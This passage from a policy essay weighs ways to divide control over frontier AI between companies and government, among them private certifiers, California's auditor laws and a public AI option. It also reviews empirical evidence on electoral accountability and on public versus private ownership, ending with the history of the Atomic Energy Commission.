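Ball would put a third party between the company and the state. A legislature would set up a commission to license several private bodies that would each write safety standards and certify developers that met them. Developers could choose whether to take part and which body to use, and the certifier would audit them once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits over injury or loss) when customers misused their models. Developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent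 would lose this protection, and it would not cover harm from a company's own use of its models.

The idea comes largely from *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, companies must choose a licensed private regulator but can switch to another. Ball makes participation voluntary, so he offers companies protection from lawsuits as an incentive to join. The developer most in need of oversight could still decline it and accept the risk of being sued.

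Ball would guard against company greed by having outside certifiers examine developers, and a certifier could lose its licence for ignoring violations. To limit official self-interest, the commission would license certifiers but not write broad rules for developers, which would leave it few favours to give. Competition should also discourage certifiers from adding needless requirements, but developers could leave a strict certifier as easily as an unreasonable one.

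There is good evidence that auditors report less truthfully when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random group of plants, auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to checks on their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Competition between certifiers may still produce better methods, but the experiment is a strong reason not to let AI developers choose and pay their own examiners.

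As a safeguard, Ball proposes that when the commission revokes a certifier's licence, all of that certifier's clients lose their protection from lawsuits. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, since another client's accident could lead to them losing that protection. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

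The threat of revoking a certifier's licence may be weakest when the certifier has many clients, which is also when it matters most. If one lenient certifier had four of the five leading developers as clients, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission would come under great pressure not to do it. Developers might then choose the same certifier because they expect it to keep its licence. A cap on each certifier's market share would reduce this problem, although there may be too few frontier developers to support many certifiers.

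Ball is open to narrower protection from lawsuits, such as a version that covers only incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. The developer could then still be sued over the $500 billion accident in the earlier example, but it could pay only a fifth of the damage. Because lawsuits can't sufficiently deter developers from taking the largest risks, the certifier would have to restrain them.

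In September 2026 California adopted a system that resembles Ball's in several ways. The state will give credentials to "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, developers do not need an audit to do business in the state, but an audit can help reduce their legal liability. That is a weaker incentive than the complete protection Ball prefers. The state will also require anyone who audits compliance with its AI laws to register. Auditors may not assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the audited work at the company within the previous 12 months.

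Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registration law, said the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The verification law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the California State Senate, so its results can't be judged yet. Governor Gavin Newsom is already considering a stronger version, and days after signing the laws he issued an order that raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies. This would let verifiers see more, but it could also make them sympathetic to the people they work beside.

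### A public model beside the private ones

Government could also build AI itself and leave the companies to build theirs. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. One form is a "public option", a service that people can use instead of a private one. Officials would decide how the public model worked, and companies would keep the final say over their own.

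Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made an early case for dividing control in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, published on Schneier on Security. They wanted the United States to develop models that small businesses and non-profits could build on, with public input on matters such as privacy and the use of unlicensed data. The government would not have to make the chips or run the data centres. They rejected the cheaper option of licensing models from the big companies because the public would not control how those models were trained.

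A public option checks company greed by giving customers an alternative. If companies sell their chatbot users' personal data, a public chatbot that protects it could win users and push the companies to improve. A public option also checks official self-interest, because people who think the public model is biased toward the government can use a private one. It would also give officials practical knowledge of AI, which the passive public fund that Kalash proposes would not. Vincent and colleagues argue that no amount of regulation can replace the experience of building AI. A company would find it harder to mislead an official with that experience about what a safety test costs.

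However, this competition does little to protect bystanders. Building a public model does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous one, and it adds another developer that could make the same mistake. A government that built models and licensed its rivals' would also be tempted to use licensing to protect its own product.

Money is the most obvious practical problem. Vincent and colleagues warn that a public model has to be competitive with private ones or risk irrelevance. In 2023 Schneier on Security put the computing cost of training a competitive language model at more than $100 million. Two years later Bostrom wrote that frontier companies' capital needs were rising into the hundreds of billions, a figure that covers much more than one training run but shows the scale of the competition. Congress would have to fund a public laboratory every year, and Ball pointed out that it has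 already left the federal export-control agency short of money. California has begun on a smaller scale. Nolan (2025) reported that the state's 2025 law on frontier AI started a consortium called CalCompute to create a public computing cluster, which gives researchers access to computing power but is not a public model.

If the budget is generous, legislators may want the contracts to go to their supporters and the data centres to their own districts, although Vincent and colleagues count choosing contractors among government's particular strengths. Schneier and Sanders concede that political constraints and a lack of competition might make public AI slower or worse. They would accept this in return for wider access, and they doubt that it is inevitable, since open-source programmers have often innovated without a profit motive. A modest public model would still be useful for research and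 everyday services, but it would do little to reduce the frontier companies' power.

### Who gets the blame, and who keeps the power

Woodrow Wilson complained in *Congressional Government* (1885) that the American system "parcels out power and confuses responsibility". The same objection applies to dividing control over AI. After an accident, the company can blame the government for approving the release, and the government can blame the company for building the system and describing it wrongly. Voters then can't tell whether to punish the officials. Courts may also have trouble assigning blame, since many US states give companies a legal defence if a product had federal approval or met federal standards.

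This objection is strongest when several parties have to approve the same thing on the same evidence, and much weaker when each has a separate task and a public record. The company then answers for the accuracy of its test results, and the regulator answers for its decision about them. A public option hardly blurs responsibility, because each model has one owner.

People who favour government stewardship also object that dividing control leaves companies with too much power. Several readers raised versions of this objection when Bostrom's paper appeared on the forum LessWrong. One suspected the model amounted to letting companies do as they liked. Another, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion, thought the plan would legitimise enormous gains for founders and early investors who had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that governments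 would still regulate the companies and could tax very large gains more heavily, as long as the tax was not confiscatory.

A third reader argued that insiders often run companies for their own benefit, even when many people own the shares. Bostrom answered that government officials and heads of charities also abuse their positions, and that critics need a reason to think the problem is worse in companies. One proposed reason is that officials answer to voters. Bostrom suspected that the comparison might depend mainly on how much one trusts the particular people likely to be in charge, whereas Madison wanted institutions that relied less on that judgement.

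Defenders of private control can object that the state would still be much stronger than the company. It writes the company's rules, controls its exports and can prosecute its managers, so a company that formally has a veto may not dare to use it. Even without the power to regulate a company directly, Ball's commission could punish it by threatening its certifier's licence. A promise not to nationalise the company does not prevent this kind of pressure, and the company would need courts willing to rule against the government.

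## Do elections make officials serve the wider public?

Supporters of government stewardship rely more on voters than on courts to restrain a government that controls AI, but rational ignorance may let officials disregard voters much of the time. Researchers have measured how much voters restrain officials, mainly on ordinary matters such as taxes, public spending and theft from town budgets.

### Whose wishes become policy

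Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, studied whose preferences best predict what the US government does. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular policy change, and checked whether each change happened within four years. They estimated support for each change among people in the middle of the income distribution ("average citizens") and people at the 90th percentile ("economic elites"), and recorded the positions of major interest groups.

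Policies were more likely to be adopted when economic elites, interest groups or average citizens supported them, with each group considered separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient was 0.76 for economic elites, 0.56 for interest groups and only 0.03 for average citizens, which they could not distinguish from zero. On this estimate, if the views of the affluent and the interest groups stay the same, the number of average citizens who want a policy makes almost no difference to whether it is adopted. Several news outlets reported that the United States was an oligarchy, although Gilens and Page had not said so.

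However, the two income groups usually want the same things. Using the same data, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of both groups took the same side on 1,594 of 1,779 proposals (89.6 per cent) and opposite sides on the other 185.

| Who favoured the proposal | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| The middle, against the affluent | 20 | 58 |
| The affluent, against the middle | 40 | 67 |

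The affluent got their way 98 times, by passing 40 proposals and blocking 58, and middle-income people got their way 87 times. The affluent were far from dominating, with 53 per cent of the wins to the middle's 47.

The win rate understates the affluent's advantage. Most proposals fail, and the middle wanted to block proposals more often than the affluent did. If proposals had passed at the same rate whoever favoured them, the middle would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87, the reverse of what happened. So the affluent won about 11 more disputes in 22 years than they would have under equal treatment. Branham and his co-authors note that even small advantages can add up over time.

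Bashir (2015) reported that popular proposals often fail whoever supports them. When at least 80 per cent of middle-income Americans wanted a change, it happened 47 per cent of the time, the same figure as above. The rate was 52 per cent when at least 80 per cent of the affluent wanted a change.

Bashir's criticism of the central estimate is weaker. He simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, and reported that Gilens and Page's method would still put it near zero more than a fifth of the time. But his procedure kept only about 5 per cent of the simulated datasets, those in which average citizens happened to look unusually weak. Without that filter, and without a step that reduced the outcomes to yes or no, the method makes this error in fewer than 1 per cent of datasets.

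### Why agreement hides influence

Suppose a town council votes on 100 proposals, and the town's richer and middle-income residents agree about 90 of them. The council would make the same decisions on those 90 whether it obeyed only the richer residents or only the middle-income ones. Only the other ten could show whom the council obeys, and costs, lobbying and chance affect those decisions too.

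Leaving out the cases of agreement does not fully solve the problem. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns gives an example in which 72 per cent of middle-income people want more school funding and 52 per cent want a higher minimum wage, compared with 60 and 40 per cent of the affluent. The groups differ by 12 points on each policy, but school funding has more support in both, so a legislature with time for only one bill would choose it whichever group it followed. Enns calls this coincidental representation and argues that it is common enough to explain why middle-income voters do not revolt.

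Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that this kind of representation is not enough. That is a good point about stewardship, since people who get what they want only because the affluent want it too have no protection if the affluent change their minds.

Eleven years later, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) made a stronger criticism. Gilens had often limited his analysis to proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 points. Enns simulated a government that gave equal weight to people at the 10th and 90th income percentiles, then applied the same limit. The poorer group's estimated influence was about zero, and the affluent group's was three times its true value. These estimates almost exactly matched those Gilens had found in real data.

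The distortion arises because proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to pass at any given level of support. Business groups may want them, for example, or legislators may have their own reasons for wanting them. Many of the proposals that poor people support most strongly are ones they like more than the affluent do, and those rarely pass. Analyzing both kinds together makes poor people's support appear to have no effect, even if more of it makes a proposal of either kind more likely to pass.

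Correcting for this does not prove that the government listens to everyone. Enns also simulated a government that ignored the poorer group, and the corrected method still suggested that the group had influence, because its views were so close to those of the affluent. He concludes that the data cannot show which income group the government follows. He also finds that Gilens and Page's three-way comparison depends heavily on how much of the agreement among the groups they attribute to survey errors.

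The views of business groups are much easier to separate from the public's, because the two are almost uncorrelated. Enns found coefficients of 3.11 for the general public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This result is more favourable to elected government than the headlines about oligarchy suggest, but it also means organised business has substantial influence of its own.

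This comparison is more relevant to AI than the one between income groups. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn that much together. The owners of AI companies are far richer, and the surveys cannot show how much influence such people have. The surveys also cover only questions that pollsters thought worth asking, and pollsters are unlikely to ask about the threshold for a classified cyber test.

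Officials may also listen to the public more at some times than at others. Mother Jones' *Congress Really, Truly Doesn't Care About the Middle Class* (2012) reported Gilens's finding that middle-income voters had moderate influence in election years, while in other years Congress responded only to the well-off. Enns criticises the data behind this finding, but the difficulty of telling the income groups apart exists in every year, so it does not obviously explain a difference between years. If the finding is right, officials would have an incentive to make unpopular decisions about AI soon after an election.

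### What happened when Brazil audited its mayors

A Brazilian anti-corruption programme gave researchers a much better way than surveys to test whether fear of losing an election changes what an official does. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery, auditing their use of federal money and publishing the results.

Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, used the timing of the audits to find out whether voters punish corruption. They studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand again in October 2004. Ferraz and Finan had audit findings for every mayor, but voters had them before the election in only some municipalities, because the other reports were published afterwards. Where auditors found two corrupt violations, publishing the report before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about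 7 percentage points, and by about 11 points in places with a local radio station to spread the news.

In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) asked whether mayors steal less when they hope to be re-elected. Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so second-term mayors cannot run in the next election. In 476 audited municipalities, mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less money than mayors who could not. The difference remained when Ferraz and Finan made several adjustments for mayors' experience and ability, which might also affect how much they steal.

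The prospect of re-election clearly reduced theft by mayors, but it did not stop most of it. Mayors who could run again took about $73 for every $100 taken by mayors who could not.

Later work suggests that courts were responsible for much of what people had credited to voters. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities that the lottery had picked before with others being audited for the first time. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made legal action against the mayor about 20 per cent more likely. They estimated that corruption fell mostly because mayors feared consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

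Attempts to get similar results elsewhere by informing voters have mostly failed. Thad Dunning and colleagues (2019) coordinated seven randomised trials in six countries and agreed in advance how they would combine the results. They found no evidence overall that typical non-partisan information campaigns change how people vote. In a trial in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus André Melo told voters whether auditors had rejected their mayor's accounts. In a survey, people said they would punish a hypothetical mayor whose accounts had been rejected, but the information had no detectable effect on how they voted in the real election.

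The results may differ because the 2003 programme produced public news. A radio report reaches opponents, journalists and neighbours at the same time, and a rival can build a campaign around it, whereas a voter who reads a leaflet may not discuss it with anybody. Publishing a technical report on an AI model might therefore have little effect unless a rival politician or a journalist turned it into a story that people could follow.

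### Governors in their last term

Many US states limit how long a governor may serve. In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), Timothy Besley and Anne Case compared governors between 1950 and 1986 who could run again with those who could not. Taxes and spending rose in a final term under Democratic governors, but Besley and Case found no similar pattern under Republicans. They argue that governors who want another term restrain themselves to build a reputation with voters, and that those who are leaving have less reason to.

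A governor in a final term has usually won at least one more election than a newcomer, so the two may differ in ability as well as incentives. James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011) separated these effects in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*. Some states had allowed governors only one term and others two, so the researchers could compare governors who had served equally long but faced different limits. States whose governors could run again had higher economic growth and lower taxes, spending and borrowing costs.

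Faster growth and cheaper borrowing are probably good for most people. Lower taxes and spending are harder to judge, because a governor might cut something that voters do not notice until it fails. These studies give much clearer evidence that elections change what officials do than that the changes serve the wider public.

The same incentive can favour a minority, as John List and Daniel Sturm found in *How Elections Matter* (2006), a study of state environmental spending from 1970 to 2000. Few people choose a governor mainly on environmental policy, but those who do can decide a close race. To attract these voters, governors who could run again raised spending in states with many committed environmentalists and lowered it in states where opponents of the spending mattered more. On AI, a governor facing re-election might similarly listen most to people who would change their vote over a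 data centre or a threatened profession.

The evidence on term limits also applies to the current president, because the US Constitution bars him from being elected again. He may still care about his party, his reputation and his ability to get bills through Congress. But the argument that he should control AI because he must answer to voters relies on a re-election incentive that only first-term presidents have.

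### Officials whom nobody elects

Career officials do not face voters, and politicians' control over their jobs can make them behave better or worse. Guo Xu (2018) studied this in *The Costs of Patronage*, using personnel and financial records from the British Empire between 1854 and 1966. The minister in London who oversaw the colonies had wide discretion in choosing their governors. Xu identified governors who had social ties to the minister, such as aristocratic family ties or the same elite schooling.

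While patronage lasted, governors with ties to the minister in office were more likely to get the better-paid colonies. They also granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less than they did under ministers they had no ties to. Both the career advantage and the poorer performance disappeared after Britain reformed appointments in 1930. Colonial governors ruled people who could not vote them or the minister out, so the effects may differ in size in a democracy. But the mechanism could still apply, because an official who owes a job to a superior's favour has less to fear from doing it badly.

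Voters can use elections to punish patronage, but a change of party can also spread it. Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022) compared Brazilian municipalities where the mayor's party narrowly lost with those where it narrowly won. Where it lost, the new party replaced many local officials, including school staff, and pupils' test scores in municipal schools fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. Scores did not fall in this way at schools the municipality did not run. An AI safety office that lost its technical staff after each election might be more responsive to voters but worse at finding dangerous models.

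Protecting officials' jobs also has drawbacks. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) linked US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Civil servants mostly stayed when the presidency changed parties. But when procurement officers worked under a president from the other party, the contracts they managed had larger cost overruns and longer delays. Spenkuch and his colleagues think low morale is the likely cause. Voters who elect a new government therefore get less than its full programme, though job protection would also make it harder for a president to use an AI agency to reward his friends.

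Officials may also favor firms that could later hire them. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners, some of whom later joined firms that represent applicants. The examiners had granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. Patents granted this way tended to be of lower quality. The case is close to AI regulation because patent examiners make technical decisions that few voters could check, about firms that may offer them better-paid jobs.

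The prospect of a private job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) traced 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and found that the revolving door was mostly associated with more aggressive enforcement. A lawyer who wins hard cases shows law firms how good she is. Officials who approve applications may behave differently because an approval pleases one firm and attracts little notice, while a court case is public. If so, an AI regulator that published the reasons for its decisions would give its staff better incentives than one that negotiated in private.

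### What voters need in order to punish a bad decision

Elections worked best in the Brazilian towns where voters learned what the mayor had done, could tell that he was responsible, and could replace him before he had another four years to steal. One or more of these conditions is often missing when decisions are made about frontier AI.

While the government's cyber test and review framework are secret, voters cannot know whether officials cleared a dangerous model or held back a safe one. In Brazil, by contrast, federal auditors examined municipalities chosen by lottery, so mayors could not choose whether or when to be audited. A similar scheme for AI might have an independent body examine a random sample of release decisions each year and publish what it could without helping attackers. Officials would not know in advance which decisions would become public.

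Even with full publicity, voters may not reward officials for preventing a disaster. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation beforehand, even though $1 of preparation prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. A safety test that stops an AI-assisted attack resembles preparation because voters don't see the attack it prevented.

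Voters would find it harder to assign blame for technical decisions about AI than for corruption in a town, where theft is plainly wrong and there is only one mayor. If a model caused harm after passing a government test, they would need to know whether the test was badly designed, the company misreported the results or nobody could have foreseen the problem. A law that made one named official responsible for clearing each model would help them assign blame, but they would still have only one vote to judge everything the president had done.

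Voters judge officials only every few years, but decisions about AI can come and go much faster. The June export controls on Anthropic's models, for example, began and ended within 18 days. If an agency cleared one frontier model a month, a president would be responsible for 48 clearances between elections. Voters could punish him for the worst of them, but that would not recall a model whose files people had already copied around the world. The prospect of punishment would deter him only if he still wanted their votes.

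Even that deterrent is weaker when a disaster is unlikely. Suppose a president has a 50 per cent chance of re-election, and dropping a safety test would raise it to 52 per cent by pleasing an industry. Dropping the test would also create a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe before the election, after which he would certainly lose. His overall chance of winning would then be 99 per cent of 52, or about 51.5 per cent, so he gains by dropping the test. An official can lose no more than his office, much as shareholders can lose no more than their shares. Voters could correct this only by judging the risk he took instead of waiting for the result, and that takes technical knowledge few of them have.

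Elections are better suited to general rules about AI than to decisions about individual models. A legislature has to publish a law on licensing, liability or data centre taxes, its members vote on it by name, and a later legislature can repeal it. Voters in the November 2026 midterms also showed that they cared about AI. Deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release on a given day is much further from what the studies of mayors and governors have tested.

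## Do public bodies behave better than profit-seeking ones?

Voters have little influence over individual decisions about AI, so the conduct of a public laboratory would depend heavily on its managers. No elected government runs a frontier laboratory, so no direct comparison with OpenAI or Anthropic is possible. But governments and companies have both long run prisons, ambulance services, power plants and water utilities, and economists have a well-known theory of which owner does such work better.

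### Cost cuts that no contract forbids

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor. The choice matters because real contracts are incomplete. If a contract could specify everything important, the government could demand the same service from either provider. A prison contract can set the number of meals a day, but it is very hard to specify exactly when a guard may use force. Whoever owns the prison decides what the contract leaves open. Economists call this authority residual control, and it is close to a steward's final say.

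In the model, a manager can work on two kinds of change that the contract does not cover. Effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e) to the public. Effort i on improving quality produces a gain worth β(i) after its costs.

A private owner can cut costs without anyone's approval. He keeps the whole saving c(e) and bears none of the loss b(e). He earns nothing from an improvement unless the government agrees to pay for it, and in the model they then split the gain equally.

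A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change, so she bargains over c(e) − b(e) and β(i), and any quality loss reduces her gain. But the government could replace her and still carry out part of her ideas. She can therefore bargain only over the fraction of the gains that depends on her, which Hart and colleagues call λ. She gets half of that, or λ/2.

Suppose a cost cut would save $10 million, an improvement would be worth $6 million, and each would take effort that costs the manager $2 million. A private owner does both, since he gains $10 million from the cut and $3 million from the improvement. A public manager with a λ of 0.4 would get a fifth of any gain, which is at most $2 million in each case, so she has no reason to do either. If the government could not do without her, her λ would be 1 and she would get half.

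The net gain to society then depends on how much quality the cost cut destroys and on how valuable the improvement is:

| Quality lost | Value of improvement | Private owner | Public manager, λ = 0.4 | Public manager, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $6 million | $10 million | 0 | $10 million |
| $9 million | $6 million | $3 million | 0 | $4 million |
| $9 million | $3 million | −$1 million | 0 | 0 |

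In the second row, the private owner makes a cut that harms society on balance, but his improvement does more good than the cut does harm. In the third row, the improvement is no longer worth his effort, so he makes only the cut, and a public manager who does nothing is the better choice.

In the general version, managers choose how much effort to make, and they stop when another dollar's worth of effort brings them only a dollar. Writing c′, b′ and β′ for what that last dollar of effort adds to each quantity gives these conditions:

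| | Cost-cutting stops when | Quality improvement stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | β′(i)/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

The private owner's condition leaves out b′, so he cuts costs too far. He also improves quality too little, because he gets only half the gain. The public manager cuts costs too little and improves quality too little, and unless λ is 1, she improves quality even less than he does.

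Private ownership is therefore better when cutting costs does little damage to quality, or when there is little to cut and public managers have weak incentives to improve the service. Public ownership is better when the damage nearly cancels the savings, provided either that improvements matter little or that public managers have about as much reason to make them as private owners do. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower.

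Hart and colleagues conclude that private firms should collect rubbish, where a badly trained worker does little harm, and that the government should conduct foreign policy, where a contract can specify almost nothing. Prisons are closer to the middle. Private ones in the United States cost perhaps 10 per cent less per prisoner, mainly because they paid guards less. A Tennessee evaluation rated all three prisons it compared as high quality, but over 15 months the private one reported 214 injuries to staff and prisoners, while the two public ones reported 21 and 51. The prisons may have reported injuries differently, so the gap is only suggestive.

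So far the model assumes a public-spirited government, which a public-choice theorist would not accept. Hart and colleagues also consider self-interested politicians. A politician who takes bribes will privatise too much, because a contractor will pay for a contract it expects to be profitable, while a public manager without job security has no future profits to share. A politician who wants to reward supporters with jobs will privatise too little. Selfish officials are therefore a reason to worry about both privatisation and public provision, and which is worse depends on whether corruption or patronage is the bigger problem in the country.

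### Faster ambulances and more deaths

The closest test of the model comes from Stockholm, where private firms and a public provider both ran ambulances. The firms received a fixed annual payment, and the county could fine them if crews were slow to set off, but not if more patients died. Dispatchers generally sent the nearest ambulance regardless of who owned it. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, therefore compared patients who called from the same small area, about 190 by 140 metres, and got a private or public ambulance more or less by chance.

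Private ambulances responded 8 per cent faster than public ones and reached the patient 7 per cent faster. But their patients were 1.4 per cent more likely to die within three years, which Knutsson and Tyrefors put at about 420 extra deaths for each year of service. Private crews left 32 per cent more patients at home and identified fewer cases of heart disease and stroke, although their patients were no healthier to begin with. The firms were not paid per patient, so the crews had no financial reason to leave people at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors think the firms saved money on staff, who worked longer hours and had less training. By a conservative estimate, the lost years of healthy life were worth much more than the county saved.

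This is strong evidence for the model, because the firms did better on what the contract measured and worse on what it left out. One reply is that the county wrote a poor contract. *Procure better*, from the Swedish research institute IFN, describes a follow-up project that tests whether stricter requirements and more expert buyers can solve the problem.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the profit motive gets stronger, using 1,674 American nursing homes bought by private equity funds. These funds buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. The study used records for millions of patients whose care was paid for by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. A simple before-and-after comparison with other homes showed only about a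 2 per cent rise in deaths, but the homes had also begun to take in healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm.

Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by using distance, because patients tend to choose a home nearby, and whether someone lives closer to a private-equity home or to another one should have little to do with how ill she is. The researchers found that going to a private-equity home raised the risk of death during the stay or in the next 90 days by about 2 percentage points, or 11 per cent. They calculated that this amounted to about 22,500 extra deaths over 12 years. The private-equity homes cut hours by 3 per cent for the assistants who provide most of the daily care, while the homes' interest payments more than tripled.

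All the homes in the study were for-profit, so it shows that owners with a stronger and more short-term interest in profit did worse than owners with a weaker one, but not that public homes would have done better. The market was also unusual in that government programmes supply about three-quarters of the revenue and families find it hard to judge care. The decline in quality came mainly from homes that relied more than most on Medicare.

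Other evidence on care for older people favours private providers. *Privatization and quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) examined mortality after Swedish municipalities opened elderly care to private providers. According to Knutsson and Tyrefors, it found lower mortality in private homes than in public ones. They suggest that the results may differ from those for ambulances because ambulance patients cannot choose their provider. That fits the model, in which competition for customers who can judge quality removes most of the reason to make harmful cuts.

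*Outsourcing Public Services* (Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson, 2019) reviewed recent studies and sorted services by how hard it is to write a good contract for them. Outsourcing had generally worked well for costs and quality where contracts were easy to write. Results were mixed for services that were harder to contract for, but the weight of the evidence favoured public provision.

### When the lawbreaker is a public body

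Public bodies do worse than private ones at obeying the law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares public and private facilities under two federal laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. It uses records for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and for 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. It adjusts for differences such as facility size and the income and unemployment of the surrounding area.

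| Type of violation | How much higher for public facilities, relative to the average |
|---|---|
| Any breach of air pollution law | About 9 per cent |
| Serious, often persistent breach of air pollution law | About 20 per cent |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | 14 per cent |
| Failure to test water or report the results properly | 29 per cent |

Public power plants and hospitals that broke the law were also about 20 per cent less likely to be fined. The evidence on other kinds of enforcement is weaker. Regulators seemed slightly less likely to take formal action against public water utilities, but the difference could be due to chance.

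Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern without assuming that public managers care less about pollution. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public one may have to persuade a city council to raise water rates, which voters dislike. If the public utility breaks the law instead, the same public pays the fine, and the regulator can hardly close the only water supplier in town. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court when it tried to build the Tellico Dam despite the Endangered Species Act, but Congress then gave it an exemption.

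The gaps in the table are modest in absolute terms, at about one percentage point in each case for air pollution. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of polluting facility, the difference between public and private was no longer statistically significant. Public facilities may also have harder work, since they often serve people whom private firms will not. Gupta and colleagues note that fewer than a third of American hospitals are for-profit, so many of the private hospitals in the comparison were probably charities rather than profit-seeking firms. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

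The results are still awkward for anyone who expects a public owner to be more careful with bystanders, because clean air is a benefit that a profit-seeking firm has little reason to provide. They are also compatible with the Stockholm study. A firm has a strong reason to meet a written standard if the government will punish it for falling short, but little reason to do more. A public body is under less pressure to cut corners where no written standard applies, but it also has less to fear from breaking the standards that exist.

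In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible" (quoted in Konisky and Teodoro). If they are right, people who want strict control over a dangerous activity might do better to leave it in private hands and regulate it.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once put a single public body in charge of making, promoting and regulating a dangerous technology. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project, and gave it a monopoly on the materials for nuclear weapons. The president appointed its five civilian members and the Senate confirmed them. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors, and made the commission responsible for both encouraging the industry and keeping it safe.

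The commission's weapons plants contaminated large areas. In December 1949, operators at the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in a secret experiment connected with detecting Soviet plants. That was several hundred times as much as escaped in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. People living downwind did not learn of the release until 1986. Hanford also has 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste, and the Energy Department believes more than 60 have leaked. The department now expects to spend more than $500 billion cleaning up Hanford and the other sites.

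Nobody outside the commission had both the information and the authority to stop this. The commission set its own safety rules, and secrecy kept most of the evidence from voters, journalists and state officials. The agencies that replaced the commission also resisted outside control. The Energy Department argued that hazardous-waste law did not cover its weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until a federal court ruled otherwise in 1984. In 1992 the Supreme Court decided that Ohio could not fine the department for past pollution at a uranium plant. Congress changed the hazardous-waste law later that year so that states could impose such fines.

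Victims also had trouble getting compensation. In 1984 a federal judge awarded damages to several people who blamed their families' cancers on fallout from bomb tests in Nevada. An appeals court reversed the award in 1987, because citizens cannot sue the federal government over policy judgements. A company could not have claimed that immunity, though it might have run out of money. Congress apologised and set up a compensation scheme in 1990, nearly 40 years after the first Nevada tests.

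With civilian reactors, the commission had two conflicting jobs. In 1957 it published a study estimating that the worst plausible reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. That year Congress limited the total compensation for an accident to $560 million, most of it from the government, because companies would not build reactors without a limit. The commission's update of the study in the mid-1960s found that an accident at one of the newer, larger reactors could be much worse, but the commission did not release those results until 1973. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its own safety researchers testified that they doubted the evidence for the emergency cooling systems it was relying on.

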